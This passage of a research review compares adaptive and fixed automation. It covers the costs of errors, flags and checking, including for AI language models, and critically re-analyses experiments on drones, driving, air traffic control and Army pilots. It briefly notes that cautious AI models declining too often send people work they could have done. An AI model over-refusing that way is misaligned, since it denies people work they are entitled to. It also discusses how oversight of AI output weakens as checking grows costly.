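Besides adding coordination costs, adaptive automation may fail more often on easy cases. In an invented example where software is free, an office receives 100 invoices, of which 70 are routine and 30 unusual. A script handles the routine ones and fails on 1 per cent of them. People handle the unusual ones at a cost of 5 each and fail on 2 per cent. An adaptive system could handle all 100 without help, but it would fail on 4 per cent of the routine invoices and 20 per cent of the unusual ones.

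The script and the people together produce 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 failures on average, and their labour costs 150. The adaptive system produces 2.8 + 6 = 8.8 failures and has no labour cost. It saves 150 but adds 7.5 failures, so it is cheaper only if a failure costs less than 150 ÷ 7.5 = 20, four times the cost of having a person handle an invoice.

The adaptive system can process every invoice, but whether it has a wider range of reliable operation than the script depends on the failure rate the office will accept. At a limit of 5 per cent, the adaptive system is reliable only on routine invoices, just like the script. At a limit of 2 per cent, it is not reliable even on routine invoices.

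Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, used the same logic to compare AI language models, putting a dollar price on each error, each second of delay, and each time the model declines to answer. To price an error in medical diagnosis, they multiplied an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit, which gives about $333. They also give a rounder figure of about $1,000. With the failure rates in the invoice example, an error priced at $333 would justify the adaptive system only if a doctor's handling of a case cost more than about $83. That threshold should be higher, because malpractice payouts leave out most of the harm to patients who never sue.

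### Knowing in advance where the system will fail

If the office can predict which invoices the adaptive system will get wrong, it can give only those to people. With perfect predictions, people would handle 8.8 invoices at a cost of 44, and about 0.2 failures would remain. This is cheaper than the script and the people whatever a failure costs.

Real flags make mistakes. Suppose one catches 80 per cent of the failures in advance but also flags 10 per cent of the invoices the system would have handled correctly. People then handle about 16 invoices at a cost of 81, and about 2.1 failures remain. The total costs, including failures, are:

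| Arrangement | Failures | Total if a failure costs 10 | If it costs 50 | If it costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script and people | 1.3 | 163 | 215 | 280 |
| Adaptive system alone | 8.8 | 88 | 440 | 880 |
| Script, with adaptive system for unusual invoices | 6.7 | 67 | 335 | 670 |
| Adaptive system with imperfect flag | 2.1 | 102 | 185 | 289 |
| Adaptive system with perfect flag | 0.2 | 46 | 53 | 62 |

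Without the flag, the office should go back to the script and the people once the failure cost reaches 20. The imperfect flag raises that threshold to about 88. Keeping the script for routine invoices always beats giving every invoice to the unflagged adaptive system, provided the office can sort the invoices cheaply.

Predictability is therefore directly worth money even if nobody needs to coordinate with the machine. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, developed this point for AI models whose reliability varies sharply between similar tasks. He describes a bridge that alternates between short, safe spans of 2 metres and long, dangerous ones of 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing spends 80 per cent of the distance on the long spans, so the average they experience is 6.8 metres. Someone who accepts an average of up to 6 metres should refuse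 to use the bridge, even though the average span is below that limit.

Doubling the number of supports cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the person still spends 80 per cent of the distance on the longer ones. Gans uses this to explain why AI models can improve on average and still fail in surprising places. A user who can see the supports can keep to the short spans, and so gets some value from a bridge that would be too risky to cross without seeing them. This knowledge is worth less once the bridge is good enough to cross without it.

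An experiment supports both points. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked people online to judge whether statements were true or false, with or without an AI model's estimate of the probability. The best arrangement let the AI judge the statements it was confident about and gave the rest to people. Showing people the AI's estimate for those remaining statements added almost nothing to accuracy. The researchers used a first round of data to predict the accuracy of five arrangements, and accuracy in a second round was within 1.6 percentage points of each prediction.

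The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues then calculated what would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best arrangement still sent a substantial, though much smaller, share of statements to people, but it was barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. This estimate covers one kind of task, in which every statement had a known answer and the people were not experts. A flag could remain valuable where errors do more harm or people know more.

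Flags of this kind work only if the AI's confidence reflects its chance of being right. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested models on 5,314 legal questions that ask for the correct holding, the legal rule a court applied. When the researchers removed the correct answer from the options, models still chose a wrong one between 30 and 86 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The more cautious models made this mistake less often, but a model that declines too often sends people work it could have done.

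### Paying people to check

If no flag is available, people can check the system's output afterwards, but getting them to check carefully costs more as the system improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves this for pay that depends only on the accuracy of the final result. Suppose checking an item takes effort worth $1, and a careful check always finds an error. A worker who gets a bonus for a correct result gains from checking only if the system was wrong. The bonus therefore has to be at least $10 if the system errs on 10 per cent of items, $100 if it errs on 1 per cent, and $1,000 if it errs on 0.1 per cent.

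The result depends on how checkers are paid. An employer can insert known errors into the work and pay checkers for catching them, however rare real errors are. Another remedy is to make failures more predictable. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look. It adds that a company may prefer a less reliable system because it keeps checkers alert.

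Checking only a sample of claims saves limited work because the sample must grow roughly in proportion to the document's length. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) considers AI-written documents, half of which contain two false claims. To be at least 80 per cent sure that a whole document is correct, a checker must examine 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80, and find no errors. To be 90 per cent sure, the checker must examine 7 out of 10, or 53 out of 80. An agent that produces eight times as much therefore needs about eight times as much checking.

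A company can reduce checking by checking only the end of a process. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model work as a sequence of steps that a company gives to people or to AI. A data scientist might let AI find the data, analyse it and draft the report, and then check only the report. Because one check covers the whole chain, adding a step requires no more checking but makes the chain more likely to fail. If each of three steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time, about one chain in seven fails, and if each succeeds 80 per cent of the time, about half fail.

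In this model, a company may give AI a step that a person would do better, because keeping the person would break the chain and require another check. Demirer and colleagues found that steps done by AI cluster in real workflows more than chance would produce, and that AI was more likely to do a step if it also did the neighbouring ones. This fits the model, although steps that suit AI may also sit next to each other for other reasons. The savings from longer chains come from not checking the steps in between, so the company also knows less about what the system did.

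Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this pressure to grow. They argue that the cost of automating work is falling fast while the cost of checking it is not, because checking depends on human time and experience. Companies then profit from using unchecked systems, partly because other people bear some of the harm. If the office with the invoices paid only a quarter of the cost of each failure, it would choose the unflagged adaptive system over the script and the people until the full cost of a failure reached 80, instead of 20. The argument is theoretical, and it is weaker where software can check the output cheaply and reliably. Catalini and colleagues doubt that AI can do this checking in general, because an AI checker may miss the same errors as the AI it checks.

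## Experiments comparing adaptive with fixed automation

People check a machine less carefully as it becomes more reliable. Psychologists have measured this tendency in operators of fixed automation, and the early designers of adaptive automation hoped to correct it. Dozens of experiments have since tested adaptive automation, but few can separate the effect of adapting the automation from the effect of giving the operator help.

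### What fixed automation costs when it fails

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* describes an experiment by Rovira and colleagues (2007) in which participants chose which friendly unit should attack which enemy unit on a simulated battlefield. One aid only listed the possible pairings, with facts such as the distance between the units. Of three other aids, one ranked the pairings, another picked the top three, and the third recommended the best one. Correct advice made decisions more accurate, especially when the aid recommended a single choice. Wrong advice sharply reduced accuracy with all three aids that gave a preference, but not with the plain list. The drop was larger with aids that were right 80 per cent of the time than with those that were right 60 per cent, probably because people had less reason to doubt the more reliable aids.

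Onnasch and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern across 18 experiments, in a meta-analysis that O'Hara and Higgins summarise. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the automation by how much of the work it did, which they called the degree of automation. They calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if performance always rises with the degree of automation and −1 if it always falls. The average correlation was +0.51 when the automation worked and −0.34 when it failed and operators had to do the task by hand. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther.

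The effect was strongest where the machine went from presenting information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlations were +0.68 and −0.90. The usual explanation, which O'Hara and Higgins give, is that operators with less to do attend to other things, so they notice a failure late and have to work out what is happening while taking over the task.

Only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and only three used experts. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator and did not find the effect. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that problems with the simulation, measures and results made this a poor test.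 Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, part of a separate exchange with Kaber, questioned whether the existing data are suitable for making design decisions about complex workplaces.

A small experiment that finds no effect is weak evidence that none exists, and expert crews are hard to recruit in large numbers. But professionals also have procedures, alarms and colleagues that a student at a desktop simulation lacks, and these may help them catch a failure that the student would miss. The drawback of fixed automation is therefore well supported for novices doing simplified tasks but disputed for professionals. If professionals don't experience it, adaptive automation has less to correct.

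Adaptive automation could reduce the drawbacks of fixed automation in two ways. It could return a task to the operator from time to time, which keeps the operator alert and in practice. Or it could help only when the operator is overloaded and leave the operator to do the task by hand the rest of the time. Most experiments have tested the second way.

### Adaptive and fixed aids side by side

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) provides the most detailed comparison. Sixteen young adults each ran twelve five-minute reconnaissance missions in the simulation described earlier. They watched an uncrewed aircraft, a ground robot and a map, and answered radio calls. Symbols on the map moved four times in each half of a mission.

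In the manual missions, participants did everything themselves. In the fixed ones, software took over identifying targets halfway through, whatever the participant's performance. In the adaptive ones, it took over at the same moment, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four movements. The results for the second half of the missions, with workload rated for the whole mission, were:

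| Measure | Manual | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Time to answer a radio call | 1.51 s | 1.48 s | 1.27 s |
| Rated workload (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The adaptive version did better than the fixed one on every measure, although the difference in answers about the situation was small enough to be due to chance. The paper reports the gain in map changes noticed as 54 per cent in one place and 34 per cent in another. The share noticed rose from 42.9 to 57.8 per cent, which is a gain of about 35 per cent, or two or three more changes out of 16 for each participant.

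Adaptation cannot explain this gain, however, because the software treated almost everyone the same way in both conditions. When the radio task was hard, every participant fell below the threshold and so got the same aid at the same moment as in the fixed missions. When it was easy, participants went without the aid in only 4 of 32 adaptive missions, so the two conditions differed in 4 missions out of 64. Parasuraman and colleagues also repeated their analysis after excluding the participants who had gone without the aid and got the same results, even though everyone left had received identical help in both conditions. The gain may have been due to chance or to some other difference between the missions.

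The researchers also compared the three participants who did well enough to go without the aid in their first easy adaptive mission with the 13 who received it. In the second half, the two groups noticed changes about equally often, which the researchers took as a sign that adaptive aid evens out performance. But three people is a very small group, and people selected for a high score on four map changes will tend to do less well on the next four regardless of the aid.

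De Visser and Parasuraman (2011) also compared manual work with fixed and adaptive aids, in a simulation where students supervised several uncrewed vehicles and looked for targets. The adaptive aid came on only when a student had many vehicles to supervise. According to O'Hara and Higgins, students found targets equally well in all three conditions. With the adaptive aid, they had better situation awareness, lower workload and more self-confidence, and they trusted the automation slightly more.

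Cosenzo and colleagues (2010) had students run reconnaissance missions with a ground robot, identifying threats and watching a map for changes. The adaptive aid gave more help when the display showed more targets. O'Hara and Higgins report that when the number of targets rose, students' threat detection got worse in every condition, but less so with manual control or the adaptive aid than with the fixed aid. When the number fell, students did best with the adaptive aid. The aids affected neither the students' workload nor how many map changes they noticed. The researchers suggested that even the easy missions may have been too demanding for a difference in workload to appear.

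In a follow-up with similar tasks, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2011) found that more automation helped whether or not the students were busy, but that switching between levels of automation hurt performance when they were busy. O'Hara and Higgins suggest that the switching distracted people who had no attention to spare. This is a problem for adaptive automation triggered by overload, because it switches levels when people are busy.

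Switching can also be disruptive in a much simpler task. Di Nocera and colleagues (2007) had students play Tetris with an aid that showed where the falling block would land. Turning the aid on or off interfered with the students' mental rotation of the block. When the game was hard, they did better after the aid was turned on than after it was turned off, and when the game was easy, the reverse was true. The switches followed a timetable, so a well-chosen trigger might have caused less disruption, but the result suggests that an adaptive aid has to help enough to outweigh the disruption of switching.

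The benefit of adaptive automation may depend on how well the help fits the task. Taylor and colleagues (2013) gave students driving a simulated robot an aid that either suited the mental demands of their tasks or did not. With a suitable aid, students performed better when the aid was adaptive than when it was fixed. An unsuitable aid helped much less and sometimes increased workload. In a study of simulated air traffic control, Kaber and colleagues (2005) found that students benefited more from adaptive help with gathering information and carrying out actions than from help with analysis and decisions.

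Results are mixed on whether adaptive aids are generally better than fixed ones. The clearest benefit is lower workload, but an adaptive aid can also distract a busy operator. The strongest performance result comes from an experiment with almost no adaptation.

### Telling good timing from extra help

Many experiments compare adaptive automation only with manual work. Wilson and Russell (2007) had people control four simulated drones and select targets to bomb. When brain, heart and eye signals suggested overload, the software slowed the approach to the target and made messages easier to reach. Performance improved by 50 per cent. O'Hara and Higgins point out that giving the same help all the time might have worked just as well.

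Even an experiment that compares adaptive with fixed automation can fail to isolate the effect of adaptation. Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2012) gave some drivers an adaptive system that sounded an alert when the car drifted in its lane, and others a display that showed the car's position continuously. The drivers with alerts kept to the centre better. But an alert attracts attention, while a display helps only when the driver looks at it, so the difference may have had nothing to do with adaptation.

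A yoked control deals with this problem by pairing each participant in the adaptive group with one in a control group. When the first participant's workload rises and the aid comes on, the partner's aid comes on too, regardless of the partner's own workload. Both get the same help for the same length of time, with the same number of switches. On average, the groups then differ only in whether the help arrives when the participant needs it.

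O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment they credit to Sebok and colleagues (2003), in which students kept a moving target centred on a screen. In one group, an aid came on when EEG signals, recorded by electrodes on the scalp, showed that workload was rising. A second group had the aid on the same schedule as the first, and a third had it at random times. The adaptive group tracked the target better than the other two and rated their workload lower.

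This is better evidence for adaptation than any comparison with manual work, because extra help cannot explain the result. But the difference could mean either that well-timed help improved performance or that badly timed help harmed it, for instance if the aid took over from a student who was coping well and handed back the task just as it became hard. The experiment also had no group with the aid always on, so an adaptive aid could still be worse than constant help.

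The 1997 experiment with the Descent Advisor, which calculates descent paths for air traffic controllers, came closer to answering both questions. Hilburn and colleagues tested a version that was always on, one that appeared in heavy traffic, and one that appeared only in light traffic. The participants were military controllers, not students, and their workload was lowest when the aid appeared in heavy traffic. This result favours well-timed help over both constant and badly timed help, but it does not establish that the controllers made fewer mistakes.

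More recent experiments have used more realistic settings or better sensors, but weaker comparisons. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) tested twelve student air traffic controllers finishing a three-year course at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. The software averaged each student's brain signals over 30 seconds. If the average rose above a personal threshold, the software hid less important alerts and aircraft that would not enter the student's sector, highlighted the aircraft that was calling on the radio, and made collision warnings more noticeable.

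Each student handled one 15-minute scenario with this help available and one without it. Both began with light traffic and ended with heavy traffic. The aid came on more often in heavy traffic, as intended, and the brain-signal measure of workload was then lower than in the scenario without help. The students also operated the radar screen faster. They rated their workload lower too, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.068).

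Aricò and colleagues ran seven statistical tests. The lowest p-value was 0.03, and the p-value for the improvement in speed was 0.045. A common correction for seven tests requires a p-value below about 0.007, and none of the results meets that threshold. The experiment also had neither an always-on condition nor a yoked one. Highlighting the calling aircraft might help a controller at any time, and if so, the brain sensor adds nothing to that part of the aid.

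Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation: automatically (dis)engaging automation during visually distracted driving*, used a camera that tracks the eyes. Thirty-one people steered a simulated car at a constant 70 km/h and had to change a CD six times on each drive. In the backup condition, people steered for themselves, and the software took over once they had looked away for 1.5 seconds. The researchers also tested the opposite arrangement, in which the software steered until the driver looked away and then handed back control. The median results were:

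| Measure | Manual | Automatic backup | Control returned when distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from lane centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Largest distance from lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Rated workload (0 to 100) | 46.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |

The software steered for 22 per cent of the time in the backup condition and 76 per cent in the reverse one. The lane was 5 metres wide, so the centre of the car left it when it was 2.5 metres from the middle. With backup, the typical driver's worst error was well short of that. With the reverse arrangement, the typical driver left the lane at least once, despite having the best average position of the three conditions. The difference in worst errors between the reverse arrangement and manual driving did not meet the researchers' strict standard of significance, but worst errors were clearly smaller with backup than with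 either.

The experiment did not test either arrangement against fixed automation. The researchers had programmed the software to hold the centre of the lane perfectly, so a version that never gave up control would have made almost no errors. Adaptive automation can outperform a fixed version only where the fixed version is imperfect. Drivers with the backup looked away from the road more than drivers without it. This did no harm in the simulator, but the same loss of attention makes failures of fixed automation so harmful.

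### What the pooled results add

In their review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins concluded that adaptive automation generally improves performance, with some unexplained exceptions. The evidence on situation awareness and workload was mixed. They expected workload to be lower than with manual work but higher than with fixed automation, because operators have to keep up with the changes.

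Johnson reached a more favourable conclusion about workload by pooling 35 studies. The results are in Hedges' g, which lets a meta-analysis combine studies that used different scales. To calculate it, a researcher subtracts one group's average from the other's, divides by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how much individuals vary, and makes a small correction for sample size:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

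Here M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, s is the standard deviation pooled across the groups, and J is the correction. J is about 0.95 for an experiment with two groups of eight people and closer to 1 for larger experiments. If workload ratings have a standard deviation of 16 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of about 8 points.

Johnson counts any improvement, including a fall in workload, as positive. The last column below converts each g into the share of people in the comparison group who would do worse than the average person with adaptive automation, assuming scores follow a bell curve. With no effect, that share would be 50 per cent.

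| Outcome | g | 95% confidence interval | Share doing worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | about 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 64% |
| Safety and handling of failures | about 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 | 62% |
| Workload | about 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 69% |

These effects are moderate, and the lower ends of the first two intervals are close to zero. Johnson adds that participants performed better with adaptive support in only about half of the studies. In the other studies, participants often had easy tasks or a fixed aid that already worked well.

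The biggest problem in using Johnson's results to judge whether adaptive automation beats fixed automation is that Johnson pooled studies that compared adaptive automation with a fixed version and studies that compared it with manual work. For example, in the workload ratings from the reconnaissance experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, the adaptive version's advantage was 8.7 points over the fixed version and 18.7 over manual work. Averaging the two gives 13.7, which overstates the advantage over fixed automation by more than half. Johnson also included studies in which the operator made the changes, so some of the benefit may come from adaptable automation.

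Readers can't separate these effects because Johnson does not list the 35 studies or give a result for each one. Johnson promises statistics in the method section on how much the studies disagreed, but the results do not include them. Two of the studies Johnson cites on workload are missing from the references. The estimates are rounded to the nearest 0.05, and all three intervals extend exactly 0.25 on either side, which is unlikely for outcomes measured in different sets of studies. The figures are best read as a rough sign that adaptive automation tends to help compared with a mixture of alternatives.

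On workload, the individual experiments fit Johnson's conclusion better than the expectation of O'Hara and Higgins. Hilburn, de Visser and Parasuraman all reported lower workload with adaptive automation than with fixed, although the result from Parasuraman's 2009 experiment has the flaw described above. Cosenzo found no difference. O'Hara and Higgins may still be right about aids that fit the task badly, as Taylor's experiment suggests.

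Neither review establishes how adaptive automation affects transparency. O'Hara and Higgins complained that many studies of situation awareness did not make clear whether participants were asked about the state of the whole system, what the automation was doing, or both. This matters because only questions about the automation are relevant to the critics' claim.

The study in their review that comes closest to providing evidence on understanding is Ryser (2003), which trained operators in a simulated chemical plant. Some trainees worked mostly by hand, some mostly with high automation, and some with different levels in different trials. Those who trained with different levels understood the automation's role best. The level never changed during a trial, so they did not have to notice or predict a change. The study suggests that training with varied levels of automation helps people understand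 its role, but it does not show that they can follow a system that changes while they use it.

### Failures and conditions outside the design range

O'Hara and Higgins found only one experiment that directly tested whether adaptive automation helps people notice failures. In Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), non-pilots steered and managed fuel in a flight simulation while software monitored the engines. For one group, the software always did the monitoring. Two other groups had to take over the monitoring for a while. One group handed it back on a schedule, and the other handed it back only if they did it badly. When the software later failed, people who had recently monitored the engines themselves were about 66 per cent better at detecting failures.

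The result supports the idea that returning a task to a person keeps them alert. It is weaker support for adaptation, because one of the two groups followed a timetable regardless of their performance. Airlines or power plants might get the same benefit by scheduling regular periods of manual work, at times operators would know in advance.

There is hardly any evidence that adaptive automation preserves manual skills, which its defenders also expect it to do. None of the studies in Johnson's meta-analysis measured skills over the long term. Two had participants do the task by hand after using the automation. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed support, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive support.

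Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*, reviewed 14 empirical papers, mostly on cars and aerospace. They concluded that adaptive automation is effective at detecting and correcting faults within the limits of its design, but that people deal better than the automation with unexpected incidents. They warned that people may overestimate what the automation can handle and leave it to cope with such an incident. Their conclusion runs against the idea that adaptive automation is most useful where fixed automation reaches its limits, although it is drawn from varied studies and not from a direct comparison of the two.

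The experiments mostly varied how much work people had, but kept to kinds of work that the aid could do. Aricò's controllers had more or fewer aircraft, and Cosenzo's students had more or fewer targets. In the driving experiment, the road had gentle bends but no obstacles, emergencies or other cars. Such tests can show whether a person copes better with a heavy load, which is part of the range of reliable operation, but not how the combined system behaves in situations its designers never considered.

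Few of these experiments measured failure rates low enough to count as reliable. In the reconnaissance missions, people with the adaptive aid still missed 42 per cent of the map changes. The driving experiment had 186 periods of distraction in each condition. Even if none of them had led to a lane departure, the experiment could only have shown with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate was below about 1.6 per cent per distraction, a rate that would be far too high for a car.

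Most of the participants were also students with little training. O'Hara and Higgins note that novices and professionals approach tasks and decisions differently, and that the simulated systems were much simpler than a control room. The results could therefore overstate or understate the benefit to professionals. Novices may gain more from help because they are overloaded sooner, but professionals may learn a trigger well enough that its changes no longer disrupt them.

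Adaptive automation needs a trigger, which fixed automation does not, and that trigger can fail. When Cabrall's eye tracker could not detect a driver's eyes, the software classified the driver as looking away. In the backup condition, this error gave attentive drivers steering help they did not need. In the reverse condition, it switched off the automated steering while the driver may have been watching the road and relying on it. The researchers recorded a few such unexpected changes and thought they had little effect on the results, but they did not set out to test the effects of trigger failure.

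## Experiments on who triggers a change and what the operator is shown

When automation takes over a task or hands one back, the operator has to notice the change and work out what to do next. Designers can make this easier by letting the operator approve or command each change, or by adding a display that explains what the automation is doing. Guidance for designers has tended to favour explanation. For example, *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a literature review for the US Army, advised giving pilots clear reasons for the system's decisions, especially when control passes between pilot and automation. A year later, the same laboratory tested explanations with pilots and concluded that they had made things worse.

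### An experiment with Army pilots

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a November 2025 report by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, describes an experiment with 24 qualified Army aviators who had flown about 2,600 hours on average. Each aviator worked through four ten-minute sessions of a desktop simulation with four tasks running at once. They had to press a button when a warning light came on, retune a radio when they heard their callsign, hold a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and pump fuel between tanks to keep two of them near a set level. Automation could take over any of the four tasks. The researchers built it to score about 80 per cent (85 on the joystick task), roughly as well as a novice or slightly better, so handing everything over was not always the best choice.

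The trigger was a workload estimate based on task demands, not on measurements of the pilots' brains or hearts. The researchers had used a computer model to score all 192 possible combinations of demands in advance, and the software looked up the score for whatever was happening on the screen. The software picked the task whose automation would help most when the score rose above an upper threshold, and picked a task to return to the pilot when it fell below a lower one. This method avoids the noise of bodily sensors, but the estimate is the same for a pilot who is struggling and one who is coping well.

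In the sessions with forced handoffs, the software made each change and the pilot could not switch the automation on or off. In the sessions with voluntary handoffs, a switch on the screen turned red to suggest handing over a task, or green to suggest taking one back, and the pilot decided whether to do so. Voluntary handoffs differ from ordinary adaptable automation because the software still tracked the workload and proposed the change.

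The opaque display showed only the switches. The explanatory display added a panel with the estimated workload and the two thresholds, so a pilot could see why a switch was happening and often that one was near. The panel also gave pilots some control over how the automation made decisions. Any difference in results between the displays could therefore come from the extra control as well as the extra information.

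The pilots rated their workload every 30 seconds and filled in a questionnaire after each session, while sensors recorded their heartbeat, pupils and gaze. To measure situation awareness, the researchers froze the simulation and asked the pilots about the present (which lights are on), the wider situation (which tasks were automated in the last round) and the future (how many seconds until the next workload prompt). They called these perception, comprehension and projection. They measured trust with a questionnaire and by how much a pilot looked at a task while it was automated, counting less looking as more trust.

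### What the results support

Vogl and colleagues concluded that the explanatory display raised workload (p = .002), that the opaque display gave better comprehension and projection, and that voluntary handoffs improved awareness (p < .001) and trust (p = .002). They recommended opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default in Army aircraft, with explanations given mainly during training, during quiet phases of flight, or when a pilot asks for them.

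The averages in their own report contradict some of this. The researchers reversed the sign of the performance scores in their workload analysis so that a higher number would always mean more workload. With the signs changed back, so that higher scores mean better performance, the averages are:

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Explanatory, forced | Explanatory, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
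| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| Radio score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Rated workload (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Gaze on fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Only two of the ten workload measures, multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score, differed significantly between the displays, and both were better with the explanatory display. The report describes both as worse, apparently because the reversed scores were misread as if a higher number still meant better performance. The pilots' own workload ratings hardly differed between the displays. The p-value of .002 comes from a test of all ten measures combined, which can detect a change in the overall pattern but cannot by itself establish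 that workload increased.

The report's claim about projection has the same problem. Pilots averaged 0.63 on projection questions with the explanatory display and 0.29 with the opaque one, which contradicts the summary. The report's conclusion credits the explanatory display with supporting projection, but credits the opaque one in the next sentence. Comprehension was better with the opaque display, as claimed, but most of the difference came from the forced sessions. When pilots approved the changes themselves, they scored only 0.03 points lower with the explanatory display.

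When handoffs were voluntary, the explanatory display did about as well as the opaque one on comprehension and rated workload, and better on average on multitasking, the radio task and projection. The data therefore do not support a general preference for opaque displays.

The case for voluntary handoffs is stronger, since comprehension averaged 0.84 when pilots made the decision and 0.64 when the software did. This difference is plausible because the sample question asked which tasks had been automated, and people tend to remember switches they pressed themselves. However, pilots did slightly better on perception with forced handoffs, so deciding about the automation may have taken some attention from the lights and gauges.

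Pilots also scored higher on the radio task with voluntary handoffs, averaging 69 instead of 44. But the automation was built to score about 80 on that task, so pilots who handed it over more often would have scored higher without performing any better themselves. A yoked control group, given the same handoffs without the choice, would have settled whether having the choice helped.

The evidence on trust is weaker than the p-value suggests. Trust questionnaire scores did not differ significantly between voluntary and forced handoffs. The only individual measure that did was the share of time pilots spent looking at the automated fuel task, which was about 13 per cent after voluntary handoffs and 26 per cent after forced ones. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as better-judged trust. The lower share after voluntary handoffs could also reflect complacency, since the automation was far from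 perfect and pilots had reason to check it. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have had to make the automation fail badly and see which pilots noticed.

The experiment compared only one panel with no panel, on one screen. Another design might put a short reason beside each switch or give it only on request. Pilots who used the panel for months might learn to read it at a glance, or stop reading it. Vogl and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, that trust may take longer to develop, and that a desktop simulation lacks the stress and motion of flight. The sample projection question was about the timing of a prompt, not the automation's next action, so the good projection scores are not evidence that the panel made the automation more predictable. The comprehension question was about what the automation had been doing, which is closer to the critics' claim.

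### When the operator commands the change

The pilots in the Army experiment only had to answer a suggestion. Kidwell and colleagues (2012) tested operators who had to think of the change themselves. Students supervised several uncrewed vehicles while analysing images, watching for targets and planning routes. In some missions they chose the level of automation, and in others the software changed it according to how well they were doing. O'Hara and Higgins report that performance and confidence were higher when the students chose the level themselves, but so was workload. Kidwell and colleagues suggested that making the decisions kept the students involved and made the system more predictable to them.

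The gain in performance was small. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) appears to describe the same experiment. When operators controlled the level of automation, they were slightly better at noticing changes but slightly slower at analysing images, the task whose automation they were managing. Highly extraverted participants tended to choose the level at which the software acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted ones preferred a level at which it waited for their consent. A fixed policy on consent may therefore suit some operators better than others.

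The software in this experiment used a performance trigger. The same laboratory had compared this trigger with automation that stayed at one level in two earlier experiments, and in both the adaptive version improved performance on the image task. In the first, the software raised the level more often than it lowered it, so people tended to end up with a lot of automation. In the second, the researchers made it easier for the level to fall, and the adaptive version still did better.

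A further experiment cast doubt on the explanation for this benefit. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, changed the level of automation according to performance for one group and elapsed time for another. The groups performed about equally well, although the level changed more often in the performance group. The experiment had 24 participants, so it could have missed a real difference. But if the result holds, the benefit came from occasional changes in level, and a schedule that operators can learn would provide it without surprising them.

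Performance triggers can also be unpleasant to work with. Sauer and colleagues (2012) trained 36 people for three hours on a simulated process-control task and then tested them for four hours, partly in loud noise. In one group, people controlled the automation themselves. In the second it responded to events, and in the third to their performance. No group performed clearly better than the others. Those who controlled the automation managed the system more actively and felt more confident, while those with the performance trigger reported the most workload, fatigue and anxiety.

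This workload result is the reverse of what Kidwell found. The tasks may explain the difference. A person supervising several vehicles has little attention to spare for choosing a level of automation, while someone running a highly automated plant may have plenty. A performance trigger also changes the automation just after the operator has done badly, so it may feel like a reprimand.

In a related experiment by the same group, 60 people controlled the level of automation themselves. Some could change it whenever they liked, some received prompts, and some had to make a choice. All three arrangements reduced the harmful effects of noise, partly because people chose more automation when it was noisy. Requiring a choice worked marginally better. People can evidently judge when they need more help, but they may do so more reliably when they have to consider it.

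Li and colleagues (2013) combined operator commands with a performance trigger. According to O'Hara and Higgins, students moving a simulated robot arm could command more or less help, and the software also changed the level of help when their performance changed, though they could override it. This combination generally led to better performance and lower workload than fixed help or either trigger alone. Asked to choose between the two triggers, the students preferred to give the commands themselves because it gave them more control and the software's unexpected changes had sometimes confused them. These remarks are some of the most direct evidence for the critics' claim, but they are opinions given afterwards rather than a test of what the students could predict.

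### When there is no time to ask

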